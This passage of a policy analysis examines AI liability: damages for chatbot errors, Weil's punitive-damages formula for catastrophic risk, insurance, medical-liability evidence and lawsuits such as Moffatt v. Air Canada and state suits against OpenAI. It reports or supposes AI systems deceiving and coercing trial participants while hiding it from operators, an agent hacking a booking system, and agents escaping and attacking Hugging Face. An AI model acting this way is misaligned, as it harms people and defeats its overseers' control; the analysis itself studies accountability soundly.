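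California's suicide protocol is the closest to a reliability rule because it concerns what the chatbot produces. Neither law sets a fixed sum for an ordinary wrong answer, and setting one for all errors would be risky. A chatbot that answers ten million questions a year with a 0.1% error rate makes 10,000 errors. At $1,000 each, the firm would owe $10 million, even if most were harmless. A legislature could more safely set a fixed sum for cases where a chatbot misstates its firm's own written terms, because a court can check the transcript against the terms and the firm can test for the error before launch.

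### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risks

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for a different kind of unpaid harm, a catastrophe that would be too large for the developer to pay for or would leave no working courts. Weil puts the limit of current insurance policies at around $10 billion, while *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could feasibly cover most or all of a loss of about $20 billion. For anything much larger, Weil would charge the developer in advance, when its system does smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been far worse.

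In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation, a ratio of 200 to 1.

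Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

punitive damages = *N* × (*C*P/*C*T) × (*E*P/*E*A)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could compensate. *C*P is the claimant's loss and *C*T is the total expected harm that courts can compensate, so the first fraction is her share of that total. *E*P measures how much the precautions that would have prevented her injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*A is the average of this measure over all compensable harm. *E*P is 1 if halving her expected harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10%.

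Suppose the same system also injures 100 other people through a simple dosage error, costing them $100,000 each. Fixing that error would not reduce the catastrophic risk. *E*P is then 1 for the deceived participants and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.5. The deceived participants still receive $20 million each in punitive damages, and the others receive none.

This condition limits punitive damages to injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Without it, a developer could reduce the damages it owes by fixing small, visible failures while leaving the dangerous tendency in place. Weil accepts that the condition doesn't fully solve this problem, because a developer that eliminated every compensable injury would owe no punitive damages, however dangerous its system remained.

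### Objections to the proposal

Weil does not expect courts to adopt this approach. They would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and accept ratios far above nine to one. They would also have to award damages for harm that never happened, for which he says there is no precedent. In *Philip Morris*, the U.S. Supreme Court made this harder by saying that the potential harm a court may consider is harm to the plaintiff. Weil points out on AXRP that courts did not follow Polinsky and Shavell's advice on punitive damages either. He thinks legislation is more likely to succeed, partly because it would give developers clear warning, but admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

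The catastrophic risk is also very hard to estimate. Experts disagree widely about it, and a jury would have to choose between them. Weil replies that any policy against catastrophic risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. He thinks random errors are tolerable as long as juries aren't biased in one direction. That is true only if the developer can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. If the right figure is $2 billion but juries are equally likely to award $0.2 billion or $3.8 billion, a developer with $2 billion would expect to pay only $1.1 billion.

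Another objection is that there may be no small failures to punish. A very capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage, or cause harm without anyone finding out. Weil agrees that his proposal works badly if developers expect few small failures. He argues that they need only think such a failure likely, because expecting a large award changes their behaviour.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that courts could easily find harms linked to catastrophic risk, and calls punitive damages an "oblique and noisy signal" of what a developer should fix. It proposes that the government insure catastrophic risks and charge each developer a fee based on the danger. Much of the money would go back to the industry for research into reducing those risks. The fee doesn't depend on a victim coming forward, but the government would have to estimate the danger before anything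 had gone wrong.

### Why small unclaimed harms are a different problem

Weil mentions small harms that only one victim in 10,000 sues over as another case for punitive damages without malice. But the refund customers' losses have already happened, and a court could estimate them from chat logs and sales records, whereas the $2 billion in the clinical trial example is a forecast of something that did not happen. The 1/*p* multiplier also rises as fewer victims claim, but Weil's award rises with the danger of the system, even if every injured person sues.

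Low claim rates can weaken his proposal too. The formula divides the $2 billion among all the expected compensable harm, so if only four of the 100 participants sue, the developer pays $80 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. The prospect of $20 million should persuade almost anyone who knows she has a claim to sue. But participants who never learn that the AI deceived them won't sue, so the developer will still pay less than $2 billion unless the court also multiplies the award to account for them.

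## Studies of whether liability changes what firms do about safety

Larger damages and higher claim rates make AI more reliable only if firms respond to the prospect of paying by taking more care. Economic theory assumes that they do, but the evidence is mixed. The effect is hard to measure because places with more lawsuits may simply have more accidents. Researchers therefore look for changes in liability that happened for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a law passed in some states but not others. Most of these studies concern American medicine, where many states have limited the damages injured patients can recover.

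### What happened to patients when states limited damages

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain and other noneconomic losses. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) used hospital records to see whether patients in these states then suffered more preventable injuries, such as accidental cuts during surgery. An early version of the study, which the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed in Jotwell, compared the five states with 26 that had not introduced caps and found that preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps. The increase was gradual, and there was no clear rise in deaths.

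This result fits the theory that hospitals take less care when carelessness costs them less. But only five states introduced caps, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in those states could explain the result. Hospital billing records also miss many injuries. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022), in a report on California's cap, used a 16% increase in injuries as the best available estimate and concluded that preventing the additional injuries would offset a significant part of the cost of raising or abolishing the cap.

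Most other studies have found less of an effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the quality of care where doctors faced more liability and where they faced less. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

| Outcome | Studies | No sign that liability improved care | At least limited signs |
|---|---|---|---|
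| Childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, excluding childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as surgical injuries and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Many of the positive results are weak. In one study of births, only two of 56 statistical tests showed better outcomes with more liability, roughly what chance alone would produce. The clear exception was Zabinski and Black's study, in which 62 of the 93 tests for nonfatal injuries outside childbirth showed significantly more harm after a damages cap.

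In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial on the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) find its answer convincing but give reasons why its 37 studies could have missed an effect. Twenty-one of the studies measured liability by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which can rise because doctors are careless. If careless doctors attract lawsuits and lawsuits make doctors more careful, the two effects can cancel out in the data. Studies of new laws mostly avoid this problem, but doctors often know little about their state's law, so they may not react when it changes.

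Only one of the 37 studies compared liability with no liability. Active-duty members of the American armed forces cannot sue over their treatment by military doctors, although the same doctors' other patients can. Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity made no measurable difference to deaths, readmissions or injuries during birth. In a later version, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), they estimated that the immunity reduced hospital spending by about 5%. So doctors did respond to liability, but apparently by ordering care that did patients little good. Private doctors might respond more strongly, because military patients who can sue have to sue the government and not the doctor.

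### Whether doctors ignore liability or barely face it

A weak response to liability is less surprising when so few patients claim. The Harvard study found that about 1.5% of negligently injured patients in New York filed claims, and Shepherd cites a later study of Colorado and Utah that found 2.5%. More than half of the lawyers in Shepherd's survey would not take even a case they were nearly certain to win unless they expected damages of at least $250,000. When a patient does win, the doctor's insurer normally pays. The doctor's premium seldom depends on his own record, because one doctor has too few claims for an insurer to estimate his risk.

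A study could easily miss an effect under these conditions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that concern for patients and for its reputation already makes a hospital behave as if it bore 20% of the harm it causes, and that liability adds another 2%. A cap that cuts its liability payments by a quarter lowers the total from 22% to 21.5%. Using the formula and the slower learning rate from the scaling-law example, harm rises by about 0.5%, which few studies could detect. If every patient recovered the full loss, liability would add 100% instead of 2%. The same cut would then lower the total from 120% to 95%, and harm would rise by about 5.5%.

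The disappointing results in medicine suggest that modest changes in damages achieve little while claims remain this rare, but they do not show that doctors would ignore liability if most victims claimed. Mello and colleagues think the poor match between negligence and claims is perhaps the largest obstacle to deterrence, and Shepherd similarly argues that uncompensated injuries have weakened hospitals' incentive to improve.

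On this reasoning, Zabinski and Black's estimate of 10% to 15% looks too large for money alone to explain. Caps may also have led lawyers to refuse more cases, so that payments fell by more than a quarter. Or doctors may dread lawsuits far more than their insurance costs would justify. In another of the 37 studies, emergency doctors' patient satisfaction scores rose by about 6.5 percentile points after someone filed a claim against them. An executive at an AI company probably takes a lawsuit over its chatbot less personally than a doctor takes a malpractice claim.

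The content of the legal standard may matter more than the size of the damages. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found no decline in quality of care after states capped damages, but some evidence of improvement when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. For AI, this suggests that a clear duty to test a chatbot against the firm's written policies could improve reliability even if damages stayed the same.

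An AI developer also has more control over its errors than a doctor does. Mello and colleagues note that some medical errors are momentary lapses, which a financial threat may not prevent. A surgeon has to concentrate in every operation, whereas a developer pays for a correction once and every user benefits. Suppose that a correction costs $50,000 and the firm pays for 4% of the harm. The correction saves the firm money if it prevents more than $1.25 million of harm. For a developer with 100 million users, that is 1.25 cents per user. The retailer with the refund chatbot would not save money by making the correction, because its customers' losses of $400,000 are below the threshold.

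Low claim rates should therefore matter less for cheap corrections by large developers than for expensive research or for checks by small deployers. Hospitals have a similar advantage to large developers because they can change procedures for all their doctors. They are also more likely than doctors to pay premiums that reflect their past claims. Mello and colleagues suggest making hospitals the main target of malpractice claims. They also support programmes in which hospitals tell patients about errors and offer compensation without waiting for a claim, which would raise the liability share directly.

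### Mass lawsuits over medical devices

Manufacturers resemble AI developers more closely than doctors do, because a single design decision affects every customer. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, in which a federal court handles many similar lawsuits together. The 37 mass litigations included 215,483 cases, an average of about 5,800 each, which is far more claims over a single problem than a hospital normally faces.

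During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to launch a new device of the same type. The drop was about half as large for competitors with similar devices. Launches recovered from around the second year after the litigation ended, and the firms did not slow down in other product areas.

Safety seems to have improved. Devices introduced during or after litigation had fewer reports of problems, and a smaller share of those reports involved injuries or deaths. The firms also filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits continued, but filings then returned to their earlier level. Galasso and Luo had no figures for how often doctors used each device, so fewer reports could partly reflect fewer patients. Doctors may also have avoided using the devices on the sickest patients. The patent results don't share these problems, but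 they come from a search for words such as "safe" and "failure" in patent titles and summaries.

The same study has unusually direct evidence on why some harms lead to claims and others do not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally publishes reports of device problems, and lawyers search them for possible cases. But from 1999 to 2019, it let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file summaries that it kept out of the public database. There were 5.8 million of these hidden reports and 8.2 million public ones. Public reports made litigation more likely, while hidden reports had no effect.

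Chat logs are similar to the hidden reports, since they record errors but only the firm can read them. If lawyers could search records of AI errors as they search the FDA's database, more errors would probably lead to lawsuits, and firms might then record less. Galasso and Luo raise a similar concern about devices, because the FDA relies on manufacturers and hospitals to report problems.

They also found that firms seemed to wait for litigation to end before launching new products, however long it lasted. One likely reason is that claimants can point to a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Such a delay would make no sense in a seven-year case about an AI model, because the developer will have replaced the model several times by the end. But fear of creating such evidence could still lead a firm to postpone a visible correction, such as a new warning, or to avoid explaining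 what it changed.

### Whether liability encourages or discourages research

Firms facing more liability may spend more on research to make their products safer, or they may give up on risky products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15% at the average level of liability costs, but reduced research at very high levels. Because they compared different firms at one time, part of the link could come from research raising liability costs. A firm that develops many new products may have both a large research budget and high insurance costs. Research spending also covers much more than safety.

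Holding a product's users liable can also affect its makers. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that when states reduced doctors' malpractice liability, inventors in those states filed fewer patents for medical devices. They think doctors who expect fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy equipment that reduces injuries. This is some of the best evidence that making deployers liable can lead developers to invest, at least when deployers can tell which products are safer. De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that the effect would be much weaker for AI buyers who cannot see how accurate a system is.

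Making suppliers liable sometimes backfires. The manufacturer Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 after its jaw implants failed, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants, which were a tiny market for them. Patents for other implants fell by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting began to recover four to five years later.

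Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen again, because large suppliers serve many small firms that could not pay for a serious accident. For example, a developer might refuse to let start-ups use its model for medical advice but keep selling it to advertisers. That would prevent some harm but would not make the model more accurate. The study counts patents and does not measure how many injuries the missing implants would have caused or prevented.

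These findings concern injuries for which many patients and lawyers pursued claims. A developer whose users recover 4% of their losses is unlikely to face the very high liability costs at which Viscusi and Moore found that firms did less research, unless courts apply a large multiplier to damages or many users join a class action.

### Cars and other accidents

Some states and countries have replaced part of the liability for car accidents with no-fault insurance, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. If liability makes people drive more carefully, deaths should rise when liability is reduced. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws increased deaths by about 6%.

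States also changed their speed limits and drink-driving laws in those years, which makes the effect of no-fault hard to isolate. Engstrom describes the overall evidence as mixed. Some researchers found marked increases in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which went furthest in replacing liability, but others found no effect in American states.

Even without liability, drivers have a strong reason to be careful, because they could die in a crash. An AI firm is not injured along with its users, so liability could affect its behavior more. But people harmed by AI, unlike crash victims, may not know that anything happened, which would weaken the effect of liability.

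Research on other accidents is no clearer. Shepherd's 2008 study, which Mello and colleagues include in their review, covered all accidental deaths except those involving motor vehicles. Of the six kinds of limit on liability it examined, two were associated with more deaths, two with fewer and two with no clear change. Limits on liability might reduce deaths by making safety products or medical services cheaper, but such contradictory results could also mean that the method is unreliable.

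### Punitive damages

*The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations in Environmental and Safety Torts* (Viscusi, 1998) compared the few states that do not generally allow punitive damages with the rest. If the threat of punitive damages made firms more careful, the states without them should have had more toxic spills and accidental deaths. Viscusi found no sign of this and concluded that punitive damages impose costs on society without making people safer.

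The law professor Theodore Eisenberg objected in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages* (1998) that a comparison of this kind was unlikely to detect a deterrent effect even if one existed. Juries award punitive damages too rarely for a large difference to appear. In the scaling-law example, the average multiplier of 1.15 from the 2005 state trials would reduce harm by only about 3%, and accident counts vary by more than that for other reasons. A chemical company with plants in several states may also follow the same safety rules in all of them.

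Viscusi's result is therefore evidence against large benefits from punitive damages as American courts award them. It is weak evidence about what would happen if courts regularly multiplied damages by ten or twenty-five. AI would be even harder to study by comparing states, because developers usually release the same model in all of them. For the same reason, strict rules in one large state could improve reliability everywhere.

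### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can set both the chance that a violator pays and the size of the payment. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2012), participants decided whether to comply with a rule when a violation might cost them money. Raising the penalty deterred more violations than an equivalent increase in the chance of punishment. This is encouraging for damages multipliers, which raise the payment rather than the chance of paying.

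The results of such experiments may depend on who takes part. Block and Gerety (1995) ran the same experiment with students and with prisoners, and found that students responded more to the size of the penalty while prisoners responded more to its likelihood. Firms may not behave like either group. Participants also know the odds of a penalty, whereas a firm has to guess how many customers will claim, and its managers may treat a very small chance as zero.

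Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2014) tested liability more directly in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, where participants played firms that could pay to make an accident less likely. Strict liability and negligence worked about equally well, and both led to more prevention than no liability. But many participants paid for prevention even when they owed nothing for accidents, so liability added less than theory predicted. Some people evidently don't want to harm others, though competition may make it harder for a company to act on that.

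### Insurance as a steady price on errors

Managers can easily ignore a small chance of a large claim, but they have to pay an insurance premium every year. If the insurer charges less for a more reliable AI system, improving the system saves the firm money before anyone sues. An insurer that covers many firms can also learn from all their claims.

Insurance cannot by itself make up for victims who never claim, because the premium covers only the claims the insurer expects to pay. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of harm a year and victims recover 4% of it, or $400,000. Halving the errors would prevent $5 million of harm but reduce the cost of claims, and so the premium, by only about $200,000.

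Even this saving depends on whether the insurer can recognise a more reliable system. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers largely failed to do so for cybersecurity. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data on what attacks cost and which defences worked. They relied on questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company configured its encryption. Most set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

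If the AI firm's premium doesn't depend on its reliability, the firm would keep none of the $200,000 and, as Shavell warned, would have less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured. Insurance can also encourage secrecy. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers cyber insurers provide after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, in case the information comes up in court.

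Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives cyber insurers more credit. It attributes the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, partly to insurers' caution. The two accounts are compatible, since an insurer can easily ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication but has trouble judging its overall security.

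AI errors may be easier to assess in one respect, because an insurer could put the same thousand questions to every customer service chatbot it covers and read a sample of real conversations each month. It could then base premiums on the error rates it measured. Schwarcz and Wolff are pessimistic even about chatbots that give customers wrong advice or prices, because these incidents vary widely and few become public. Their objection is weaker where the insurer can see the logs, but they expect firms and brokers to resist intrusive checks, as both did in cybersecurity.

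In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer more than makes up for the insured firm's weaker incentive to be careful. The insurer could do this by, for example, monitoring the firm, leaving it to pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover unsafe practices. Trout argues that there is more room for improvement among firms that would otherwise be badly underprepared, including those that could not pay for the harm they might do, those racing for market share and those whose founders are too optimistic.

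Trout therefore sees the most promise in insurance against catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers. He expects less benefit from insuring small losses and accidents to customers, since customers can already punish a bad product by leaving. That reasoning does not apply to errors that customers never notice, but insurers would not help much with those either unless a regulator or a class action first made the firm pay for them. Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owns alone, because that would leave the risk with the developer.

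### Insurers' withdrawal from AI

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 insurers applied this year to exclude AI from their business policies. According to an April report by The Information, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Most existing policies still cover AI because insurers wrote them without considering it, but many businesses could lose that coverage when they next renew. CSIS sees the main problem as insurers' inability to see which models a business uses, what it uses them for, or whether it has safeguards.

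A small market for dedicated AI insurance is growing. Munich Re, for instance, evaluated an AI system for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, a kind of direct testing that cyber insurers seldom managed. But dedicated AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per business. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in a single settlement.

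Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the gap to close, noting that cyber insurance also began with very limited policies and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. That growth is a good reason to expect more insurance for AI, but it does not show that cyber insurance made companies more secure. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify companies' defences. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to check firms' safeguards, which would give insurers some of the information they lack.

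In the meantime, exclusions affect rich and poor firms differently. A large retailer without cover has to pay for its chatbot's errors itself, so it has more reason to prevent them than if an insurer covered them for a fixed premium. A start-up that cannot pay has less to lose, and its victims may get nothing. CSIS warns that many businesses will treat uninsurable uses of AI as forbidden. This seems plausible for software that diagnoses patients, where one mistake could cost millions. It is much less likely for the refund chatbot, because the retailer expects to pay only $22,000 for misleading 10,000 customers.

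## Case reports: private claims, government suits and fines against AI firms

The closest real case to the refund chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt spent C$1,630 on two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after a trip.

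Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason for customers to have to check one part against another. It found the airline negligent and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

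According to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI. This did not affect the result. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case gives little indication of how much testing would have counted as reasonable care.

An award of this size gives an airline almost no reason to spend money on its chatbot unless many other customers claim too. Suppose 1,000 passengers had received the same answer and each lost the same amount, about C$651,000 in total. If only Moffatt claimed, the airline would have paid for 0.1% of the harm. A correction costing C$50,000 would have prevented C$13 of harm for every dollar spent, but it would have saved the airline money only if at least 62 passengers had won awards like Moffatt's.

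Moffatt was an unusually persistent claimant who kept a screenshot of the answer, exchanged emails with the airline for months and brought the case without a lawyer. The error was also easy to discover, because the chatbot promised more than the airline would give, and any customer who relied on the promise would find out when the airline refused to pay. The refund chatbot promises less than the retailer owes, so its customers leave without asking for what they are owed. A firm that corrects its chatbot only when customers complain will therefore mostly fix errors in the customer's favour and leave the ones that save it money.

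The ruling may not have changed the chatbot, because one complaint with a screenshot had already alerted Air Canada to the problem. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an employee admitted to Moffatt that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

### Other private claims

Later claims over false statements by AI have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had generated a false answer for a journalist, stating that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the host conceded that he had lost nothing.

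The activist Robby Starbuck did better against Meta, whose AI had said he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 without saying whether it had paid him, and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. He was well known, and other people could tell him what the AI was saying about him.

A client with a contract is in a stronger position. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government the last instalment of a fee of about A$440,000, because a report it had written partly with AI cited works that did not exist. A university researcher had noticed the false references. Deloitte, the deployer, gave the refund, and nothing suggests that the model's developer paid any of it.

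The largest group of private suits concerns harmful conversations. Character.AI has settled, for undisclosed sums, with families who blamed its chatbots for teenagers' suicides and self-harm. Before settling, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June. Courts have also rejected attempts to defend chatbots with Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe five more private complaints from two days in October, one of them a proposed class action over children's data.

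By far the largest AI settlement of 2025 was over copyright, not errors. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, for downloading pirated copies of books. The authors had a list of the books, a law that set damages for each one and a class the court had already certified. People who receive wrong answers from a chatbot usually have none of these.

Public cases are a poor guide to how much firms pay for AI errors overall. Customers who get a quick refund have no reason to sue, those who never notice the error can't, and many settlements are confidential. The cases that become public mostly involve deaths, well-known people and a few claimants as determined as Moffatt. If there are only ten such cases a year, the reason could be that AI harms few people, that firms settle complaints promptly or that hardly anyone claims.

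Axios reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person lost only one class and probably couldn't tell that an AI agent was responsible, so the harm could easily go unclaimed.

### Which errors Europe's new product liability law reaches

The EU's revised product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will make some claims over AI easier to win. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December.

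The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective products, meaning products less safe than people are entitled to expect. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet. The directive's introductory notes say the law should treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. If one firm builds a product around another firm's defective model, an injured person may be able to sue both.

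Claimants also get help with proof. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

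Firms cannot use their terms of service to exclude or limit this liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect on it. A person has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. This helps people who discover the cause late, although the right to compensation normally expires after ten years.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. The table applies these rules to some possible AI errors. Its last column gives the most obvious alternative claim, which depends on national law.

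| Error | Does the new directive apply? | Another possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot denies a customer a refund she is owed | No, the loss is purely financial | Contract with the shop |
| Medical software recommends a wrong dose and injures a patient | Yes, if the software is defective | Negligence by the clinic |
| An AI agent deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, if the agent is defective | Contract, subject to the terms of service |
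| An AI agent deletes a company's customer records | No, the data are professional | Contract, subject to the terms of service |
| Screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant | No | Discrimination or data protection law, if someone broke it |
| A chatbot falsely accuses a stranger of a crime | Not for damage to reputation | Defamation |

A wrong answer that leads to an injury is a harder case. The introductory notes say that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the physical paper.

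A chatbot could give the same advice. Its developer might argue that the answer is only information, like the newspaper's advice. The injured user would reply that the chatbot is software made to produce answers, and that it malfunctioned. The user's argument seems stronger, because the notes describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", but the directive does not settle the question.

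Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. They did not argue this in the American cases that Ramakrishnan found, but European law gives them more reason to try.

The directive therefore most helps people with serious injuries, who are already the most likely to seek compensation once they blame someone. It will do little for people with small financial losses, and it cannot help an injured patient who does not know that software contributed to her treatment.

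A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of the gap. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 to help people who sue under national negligence rules, including over harm that product liability leaves out. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The directive would not have created a right to compensation where national law gave none, so people still could not have claimed for some purely financial harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

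### Orders about accuracy

A government can act even when no one files a claim, because it enforces a duty that the firm owes to the public. It still has to find out about the error, have the staff to pursue a case and consider the case worth bringing. The firm must also have broken a law.

In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security in its shops. The agency said the system had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters thousands of times, and that Rite Aid had not tested its accuracy before using it. Staff followed innocent customers and sometimes accused them. Rite Aid had not told customers about the system, so most had no way of knowing they had a complaint against its software.

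Other orders concern firms' claims about accuracy. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that such figures were misleading, and the company settled in September 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and paid no penalty.

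WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes the terms Pieces must follow. For five years, if Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also warn customers of known limitations and of uses that could harm patients. The terms do not require the software to make fewer mistakes, and Pieces could comply with the advertising rule by no longer publishing accuracy figures.

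The order could nevertheless strengthen the incentive for accuracy. A hospital would struggle to check the advertised rate itself, because it would need to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. If De Chiara and colleagues are right that developers invest more when buyers can see a product's accuracy, a reliable published rate might do more to encourage that investment than a small fine. But Pieces pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations, so hospitals might still be unable to compare two companies' figures.

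### State lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely mainly on consumer protection law and allege that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe while it was harming people. They say it encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions.

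Part of the states' case concerns ordinary reliability. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable" and cite poor tax advice among the harms. A person who lost $200 by following that advice would rarely sue, but a state can include thousands of such losses in one case.

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that outside experts review its behaviour. In August the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around subjects such as suicide. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before that release. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

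In November, California's Attorney General filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over an incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that they had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

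California wants a court to order changes as well as impose penalties. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the general public's rights. The nuisance claim matters for incentives because a firm can avoid it only by changing what it does, not just by promising less, which is enough to avoid a deception claim.

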